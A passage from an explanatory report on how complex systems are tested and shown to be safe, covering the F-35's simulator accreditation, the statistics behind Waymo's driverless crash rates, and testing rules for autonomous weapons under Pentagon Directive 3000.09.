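The Joint Simulation Environment is at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. F-35 pilots sit in cockpits with the aircraft's full controls and displays, under domes that show the view outside. A model called F-35-in-a-Box runs a version of the fighter's own software. Other military pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar domes with generic controls. Computers simulate the surface-to-air missiles, the landscape and the supporting friendly aircraft. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*,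 the simulator offered more types of modern threat, in greater densities, than the test ranges could.

The 64 missions were 31 attacks on defended targets, 22 defences against cruise missiles and 11 defences against enemy fighters. Since people flew the aircraft on both sides, each mission ran at the speed of a real battle. Most of the pilots had practised in the simulator beforehand.

### How officials accredit a simulation

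Officials first state what they will use the simulation for, which here was to complete the initial operational test of one aircraft configuration, Block 3F. The accreditation did not cover later software, so testers could not use the simulator to evaluate versions 30R06 and 30R07, which crews had already flown.

Engineers then need flight data to compare with the simulation. The test aircraft carried a pod that recorded sensor data and threat warnings, and equipment on the ranges recorded each engagement. Schmidt (2024), then director of the test office, told a House subcommittee that the range data were essential for accrediting the simulator.

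The next job is to measure how far the two disagree. Suppose that in ten real flights an F-35 detects a certain target at 100 kilometres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres, and that the average over 1,000 simulated flights is 104. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real flights, so the 95% interval for the disagreement is

4 ± 2.26 × 10 ÷ √10 ≈ 4 ± 7 kilometres

The simulated radar's detection range could be anywhere from 3 kilometres too short to 11 kilometres too long. Thirty more real flights would roughly halve this interval, but a million more simulated ones would not narrow it. An error of 11 kilometres could decide who shoots first, yet a careless analyst might report that the simulator agrees with the aircraft because the interval includes zero. Officials therefore have to settle in advance how much error the intended use can tolerate.

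Finally, they record the model's remaining faults and where it should not be relied on. The Joint Simulation Environment began its trials with 65 known deficiencies, including some in the F-35 and threat models, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. The programme's executive committee accredited it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The test office reviewed the measures for dealing with the deficiencies, judged that the tests would be adequate and allowed them to proceed.

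Some models cannot go through the comparison. During the range flights, a program simulated the warnings that F-35 pilots would receive of approaching missiles. It assumed perfect tracking and could produce a radar warning even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that these warnings were very probably better than pilots would get in combat and sometimes biased the results in the F-35's favour. Nobody could say by how much, because checking would have required testing the aircraft against live missiles.

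The whole simulator has a similar problem. Testers needed it because the ranges could not reproduce dense modern defences, so they also had no flight data from such defences to check it against. They could compare the simulated F-35 with the real one in easier conditions, but had to extrapolate its behaviour among many modern radars. They relied on intelligence to model the enemy's missiles and radars.

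### From 2017 to full production

In 2016 the programme still planned to start operational testing by August 2017, according to DOT&E's *F-35 JSF*. Crews flew some early trials in 2018, and the formal test began that December. By September 2020, DOT&E reported, only two missile trials and the 64 simulator missions remained. The missile trials were over by June 2021, but engineers kept finding deficiencies in the simulator, which delayed the missions for another two years. Pilots flew the last simulator mission on 21 September 2023, according to Defense News' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023).

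The test office finished its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March. American law forbids full-rate production before operational testing, but the decision came too late to control much, because Lockheed Martin had already been building the aircraft for nearly 13 years. By the time the simulator trials ended, it had produced 628 for the American forces.

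Schmidt told Congress that the testing had been adequate to evaluate the F-35 in the conditions set out in the test plans. How well the aircraft performed in those conditions is secret. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a copy of the report with the overall conclusions and the results of the simulated battles blacked out. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) quotes an unredacted finding that the reliability and availability of the American fleet remained "below service expectations".

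POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* argues that officials ignored serious failings when they gave the approval. The built-in gun of the Air Force version could not hit its targets, and every F-35A that flew in the trials fell short of the standard for its stealth coating and shape. Both failings are good reasons to question the decision. They were found on real aircraft, and a simulator could not have discovered either, because engineers must know about a fault, such as a badly mounted gun, before they can model it.

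### What the simulated missions can establish

The simulator let testers fly against defences that no range had. It also lets them restart a battle from the same position and change one thing, which is impossible over Nevada because the weather, aircraft and fuel state differ every day. Carroll Quade, the test office's acting director, writes in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", and that simulations need continuous checking against physical tests.

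But 64 missions are few. The plan for the attack missions varied eight conditions, such as day or night, the range of the enemy's missiles and how well the pilots knew the target's location. Two of the conditions had three settings and six had two, which makes

3² × 2⁶ = 576

combinations, although some were impossible because the Marine version could not yet carry every weapon. Testers flew 20 valid attack trials in the air and 31 in the simulator. They chose the combinations statistically, so that they could compare, for example, all the night missions with all the day ones. This is an efficient way to estimate the effect of each condition, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when several conditions coincide. Even if all 31 simulated attacks had succeeded, the 3/n rule would show only that the chance of failure was below about 10%.

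The simulated aircraft were also in better condition than real ones. The plan for the attack trials over the ranges called for two formations of four F-35s, with a single version in each formation. Only seven of the 20 trials met it, mainly because aircraft were waiting for repairs or parts. POGO notes that no version was ready to fly more than 62% of the time during the tests. A test squadron had six aircraft. If each was ready 62% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having at least four was

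Σ (k = 4 to 6) C(6, k) 0.62^k 0.38^(6−k) ≈ 59%

and the chance that two squadrons would both manage it was about 34%, or seven trials in 20. In the simulator, all the aircraft the plan called for were available every time.

Wear also affects stealth. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects radar signals. If damage to the coating doubled the cross-section, a radar could detect the aircraft about 19% farther away. DOT&E lists as one of the simulator's limits that it does not include such degraded conditions.

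The cruise-missile missions show that a simulator does not automatically remove the limits of a test range. These missions made up a third of the simulated trials, but the test office judged that their limitations, like those of the flights over the ranges, prevented testers from assessing the F-35's performance from start to finish. Like the simulated wars planned for SDI, the missions can include only threats that somebody has modelled. The test office has since asked for money for better threat models.

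### An aircraft that changes faster than its model

In September 2023, the simulated F-35s ran software version 30R02, the version in use when the formal test began in 2018. Crews had finished flight-testing a later version, 30R07, more than a year before the simulation. The test office accepted the old version because the updates had added little new capability, but the lag matters more as the programme tries to add weapons and electronic warfare.

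The updates have not gone well. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, compares the last three versions for the older computers that most of the fleet carries:

| Software version | Attempts planned | Attempts needed | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | March 2023 | not yet released |

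Testers halted work on 30R08 in February 2024 because it was unstable and had serious faults, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024. They resumed limited testing that October. The programme delivered no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Testers filed 17 more reports of deficiencies in 30R08 that year, six of them in the most serious category, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. These faults strongly support Littlewood's rule that testers should treat a changed program as a new one.

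Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. The official reliability figures therefore miss some of these failures, and engineers have poor data for reproducing them in a simulator.

Every major update also needs a new F-35 model and a new accreditation. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2024 gave fiscal 2026 as the expected date for the 30R08 accreditation, but by March 2026 this had slipped to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The programme had ordered a model for only one release beyond the one due the following year, which DOT&E called "unacceptable". The programme office says it will order more as its upgrade plans become firmer.

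### Digital twins and testers who arrive late

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers keep updating to match the real one. The F-35's model would need much more frequent updates to qualify. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that few Pentagon policies require testers to use digital twins. The policy for developers' tests requires testers to consider them for some software programmes, but not for the types of programme that account for most spending on weapons. GAO also examined documents from eight weapons programmes and found none that considered digital twins for testing.

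Testers often join a programme too late to ask for what they need. Officials from nearly half the programmes told GAO that they had not consulted testers when planning how to buy the weapon. Air Force testers said that obtaining data and models from a contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Disputes over licences for F-35-in-a-Box similarly helped to delay the modernisation of the F-35 simulator.

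GAO's case for involving testers early is convincing, because the Pentagon can most easily secure rights to a model before it signs the contract. GAO's case for digital twins relies mainly on how leading companies develop products quickly. Those companies can check a twin against a product that customers use every day, but the Pentagon would still lack data from the war that a fighter's twin was meant to predict.

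The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had already drafted a policy that would involve testers in writing requirements and contracts. In November 2025, after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft report, the Secretary of Defense ordered officials to modernise test facilities and reduce oversight of testing. Better facilities could supply more of the flight data that simulators need, but with less oversight, fewer independent people would check whether a contractor's model matches those data.

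## Self-driving cars: how many miles would show that they are safe

Unlike the F-35's testers, developers of self-driving cars can test on public roads, in the same conditions that customers will meet. But fatal crashes are so rare that a long drive without one is little evidence that a car is safe. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

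### The RAND calculation

By the 3/n rule, a fleet would show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers if it completed this distance without a death:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. By 2015 Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

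Even a fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death.

Once deaths occur, testers have to compare two rates. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, so that their rate λ_c is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the human rate λ_h is 1.09. The cars' total over n miles typically varies by about √(λ_c n) through luck alone. To stand out with 95% confidence, the difference between the totals has to be 1.645 times as large as that:

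(λ_h − λ_c) × n = 1.645 × √(λ_c × n)

n = λ_c × (1.645 ÷ (λ_h − λ_c))² ≈ 5 billion miles

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Random variation would hide the improvement half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the distance needed, so a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show.

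Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times, so the distances shrink by the same factors:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

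Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before sale. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why they had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would already be in public use, and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

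Billions of miles are also needed only to show modest improvements. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths would be enough to show that it was safer, and the car would have an 87% chance of meeting that standard.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. About 100 million of those miles came in the previous six months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take 55 years.

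Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*. This was too pessimistic about injuries, because the improvement turned out to be much larger than 20%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers that covered only 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's latest figures imply these totals:

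| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here allow for chance variation in Waymo's totals but treat the human figures as exact, although they are also estimates. Waymo bases them on police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and counting only passenger vehicles. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for any reported injury to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

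Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. If human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight in its centre, and did three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, the city's average would be 3.5. A taxi fleet that was just as safe but did three-quarters of its driving in the centre would have a rate of 6.5, so comparing it with the city's average would make it look worse than it is.

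This method has been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* studied the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures, and found a pattern consistent with that result.

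### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own comparison with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Because companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

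The choice of human benchmark can affect the result more than statistical uncertainty does. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, researchers working for insurers, put the figure at about 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most and adjusts for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues made no such corrections, and their area included Oakland and other places outside the city. Waymo therefore claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while their independent study found 76% fewer there, and only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Waymo has fewer crashes by both methods, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the narrow statistical intervals suggest.

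Injuries fell partly because Waymos often drive with nobody inside, as in almost half of the 64 crashes. Empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is still an "unlivable standard", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate as they do for the average driver. But a driver with half the average number of injury crashes would still have nearly three times as many as Waymo.

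Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment.

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. In October 2025, near the Golden Gate Bridge, a routing error sent one of its cars onto a motorway it was not qualified to use. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how the car stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. The comparison leaves this crash out both because nothing touched the Waymo and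 because it happened on a motorway. The contact rule is fair as a comparison because police records also omit untouched vehicles, but it can make a car that causes a crash by stopping look safer than it is.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the 78 involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo plausibly contributed, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although odd braking might be expected to cause more of these collisions. The uncertainty range for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

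### Can Waymo claim to cause fewer deaths?

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation requires a record without deaths, and people have died in at least two crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the collision threw him in front of another car.

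Other people's driving played a large part in both crashes, but the human figures also include crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to count them. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper 95% limit on the death rate is

6.30 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

or about twice the national average in the RAND report.

That average includes rural roads and motorways, so it is not the best benchmark. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than one based on deaths because it includes every vehicle involved. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet with the human rate would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are safer,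 but it just misses the usual 5% standard, and one more fatal crash would weaken the evidence considerably.

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Its miles do support the claim that its taxis have had far fewer crashes with injuries, including serious ones, than average human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities. They do not yet support claims about motorways or other companies' cars.

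### How far do old miles count?

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, only the miles since the last change would count. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles.

That is enough to check for injuries, since human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 11. Human drivers would have only three or four crashes with serious injuries, so a month without any would be just enough to support the claim that the new version was no worse than the average driver. A month of driving would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

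Waymo defends pooling miles from different software versions because smaller groups of miles give weaker statistics, and because recent miles make up most of the total. Researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems in studies of automatic braking. But pooling can hide a bad update. If a new version tripled the rate of injury crashes for a month, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%.

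Miles driven with earlier software are better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about its latest version. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, when Waymo drove four times as far. Several versions in a row with low crash rates are a good reason to expect the next to be safe too, as with the long line of successful airliners, though any version may contain a new fault.

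*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies a method from insurance to driverless cars. When a customer has a short record, an insurer blends it with the record of a larger group and gives the customer's own record more weight as it grows. A new version of the software could likewise be judged partly on the record of earlier versions, with its own record counting for more as it grows. Someone would still have to judge how similar the versions are, and that judgment would differ between a new map and a new set of sensors.

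### New cities and simulated miles

Moving to a new city changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, so its record is weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

Early figures from a new city can mislead in either direction. In Austin in 2024, the independent study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta it reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes after 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would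 have none about 15% of the time.

Developers can also simulate driving in places and situations where they have few real miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence where there are still too few real miles to judge. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces braking, visibility and the other driver's reactions. Reconstructions of human crashes also leave out those that only a driverless car would cause, such as one that starts when a driverless taxi stops in a motorway lane.

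### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and at junctions, blocking other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone has to stop and take turns. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited for answers.

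This can happen quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive ten, so no car waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After five minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer.

This was a common-cause failure, because the separate cars all depended on the same traffic lights and the same remote staff. Millions of miles with an occasional traffic light out would show that one car could cope, but testing whether the whole fleet could cope requires a citywide power cut, real or simulated. Each power cut is only one trial, just as AT&T's month of service in 1990 was only 30 trials of its network. Crash statistics would also miss most of the harm, because they don't count cars that block fire engines.

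Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It had introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A safeguard that works for 50 cars can become a bottleneck for several hundred, so the company would need to test it again as the fleet grows.

A Chinese service had a similar failure in April 2026. Understanding AI reports that Apollo Go's taxis suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, including on motorways, and that this seemed to cause several crashes. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders cannot compare Apollo Go's record with Waymo's.

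### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus switches on its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and in October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

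In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The recall consisted of an update that Waymo had already installed. The Austin district reported further illegal passes after the company's changes, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

None of this showed in the crash rates, because the cars had not hit any of the children. As with a reactor's shutdown system, the useful measure of this fault is the probability of failure each time the situation arises, not the number of failures per mile. Suppose that Waymo's cars drove four million miles in Austin that autumn and met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. Nineteen illegal passes would be only one in about 210,000 miles, but the cars would have failed at nearly 5% of the 400 buses they met.

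Testing how often a self-driving car fails to respond correctly to a stopped school bus also takes much less driving. If a car handled sixty staged encounters correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 5%. The encounters would have to vary as they do on real streets, with some buses partly hidden, on the far side of the road or just starting to flash their lights. Ordinary driving in July would add many miles but few such encounters, because most schools are closed.

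Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, covering nearly 4,000 cars, after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recalls are consistent with the low crash rates, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one uncommon situation badly. Every car runs the same software, so they all handle that situation badly until the company repairs it.

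### What regulators ask for now

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Major regulators now rely on some combination of a safety case, audits of the company and reports of incidents on the road, and none requires a set number of miles.

United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It now allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. A manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and let the approval authority audit how it manages safety. The authority also tests the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must report safety-critical events after the car goes on sale. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, based on a safety case. The United States does not take part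 in the UN approval system.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard addresses Streetsblog's complaint about the average driver, but nobody has crash rates for careful and competent drivers alone, so companies will have to rely more on tests of particular situations and on argument. The Act makes a company responsible for how its cars drive, provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, and makes it a crime to give regulators false or incomplete safety information. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services before then.

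American federal law does not require self-driving systems to be approved before they go on the road, though some states, including California, require permits. Companies certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. Waymo voluntarily writes a safety case and uses it to check its process for approving new software. That process did not prevent the failures with school buses or during the power cut, which is a strong reason to combine safety cases with independent reports from the road.

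NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and in June 2025 it raised the threshold so that fewer minor crashes have to be reported. The quality of the reports depends on what companies disclose. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, did not fully report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost everything important, including its descriptions of the crashes.

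The federal rule also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. They want companies to report miles every month by location, and to state whether a person was supervising. Even these reports would not have revealed the illegal passes in Austin, because they involved no crash. The school district found the passes through cameras on its buses.

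## Autonomous weapons: a rule that requires realistic testing

An autonomous weapon has to work against people who jam it, hide from it and lure it towards the wrong target, whereas other road users make mistakes around a self-driving car but few try to deceive it. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some have a human supervisor who can stop an attack, but they can fire without that person's approval.

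### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive was still in force in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described a Senate committee's plan to write the directive's review process into law.

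Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In 2012 the Department of Defense required them to "ensure" this. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, called the new wording softer. It is also more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work. The directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient, but it makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

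Testing has to continue after the weapon enters service. Whenever engineers change it, they must check that its critical safety features still work, and a large change may require a new operational test of the whole system. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or the enemy that require more tests.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They check the test plans or results, the legal review, and whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment need not come at the moment of firing. A commander can study an area, decide to launch, and let the weapon choose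 its targets there. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The second exemption seems to cover air-defence systems such as Patriot, even though Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers.

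### An enemy that looks for the weak point

Suppose that a weapon hits 90% of its targets when satellite navigation works and 10% when the enemy jams it. Testers who expect jamming in one attack out of 20 would predict a success rate of

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%

If the enemy notices the weakness and jams every attack, the rate falls to 10%, even though the weapon is the same. Testers of self-driving cars can average over road conditions, but an enemy looks for the worst condition and tries to create it every time. A red team can search for that condition first, but only among the conditions it can think of and stage.

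Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, lost its accuracy in this way. It is not autonomous, because it flies to coordinates that soldiers give it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and that six weeks later Russian jamming had cut the figure to 6%. The 70% figure may have been correct at the time.

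### Recognising targets from examples

Software that selects targets usually learns to recognise them from thousands of labelled pictures. Nobody writes down a rule for what a tank looks like, so engineers have no specification to prove the program correct against. They also cannot tell from the code, as they could with an ordinary program, which pictures it will treat alike. They have to test it on pictures and count its mistakes, and the resulting error rate applies only to scenes like those in the test.

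Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described a test of a robot built to detect people. Engineers spent six days improving its software while US Marines walked around. On the seventh day, eight Marines had to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Its software had been trained on people walking, so a longer test with walking people would have raised everyone's confidence in it without revealing this weakness.

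The engineers could then have added somersaults and boxes to the training pictures. The Marines would presumably have tried something else.

### Every update restarts the count

Suppose the Pentagon wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one no more than once in 1,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, testers need 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake. At 50 a day, that takes 60 days. But if developers have to release new software every two weeks to keep up with the enemy's jamming, testers can complete only 700 encounters with each version. Even if the drone makes no mistakes in those, they can show only that it errs no more than about once in 230 encounters.

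The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour, but each correction must then be tested too. For these tests, the directive recommends automated tools such as simulation wherever possible. Engineers can also keep the software that recognises targets separate from the navigation software that resists jamming, and update only the second. The 3,000 encounters would then still count, as long as the update does not change the camera's view, for instance by making the drone fly lower.

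A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied these problems for the Air Force. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), found that the service still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems and recommended testing them throughout their lives. In December 2024, the Pentagon's test office issued a manual for operational tests of AI and autonomous systems, which can help testers choose better trials but does not reduce the number they need.

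### The drone boats off California

The US Navy wants large numbers of small uncrewed boats, partly to help defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. Several tests of these boats went wrong in 2025.

In one incident, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water, and he was rescued. In a July test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water beyond. BlackSea built one of the two boats and its rival Saronic built the other.

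Reuters reported in August 2025 that both accidents involved software failures and human error. A person with direct knowledge of the accidents said communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats rejected their commands during a Navy exercise that May, which used software from the defence company Anduril. The boats stopped where other vessels could have hit them. Stopping was their built-in response to a problem. This is a sensible precaution for one boat in an empty sea, but a dozen stationary boats are an obstacle and would be easy targets in a war.

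Testing boats one at a time reveals little about how they affect one another. Ten boats form 45 pairs and 100 boats form 4,950, and any pair might collide or confuse each other's sensors. Testers cannot stage every arrangement, so they need simulations of the whole fleet as well as exercises at sea. They could have anchored an old hull in a moving boat's path to find out more cheaply whether it avoids a stationary one.

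In these accidents, the boats had trouble with towing, stopping and avoiding each other in peacetime trials, before any enemy had tried to jam or deceive them. Nobody died, and Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing equipment quickly. The accidents do not show that the Navy was wrong to test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill whose text dates from 8 December, has a section on requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed boats.

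### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine has lost far more drones than any test programme has. RUSI, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that the country was losing about 10,000 a month, many to Russian electronic warfare.

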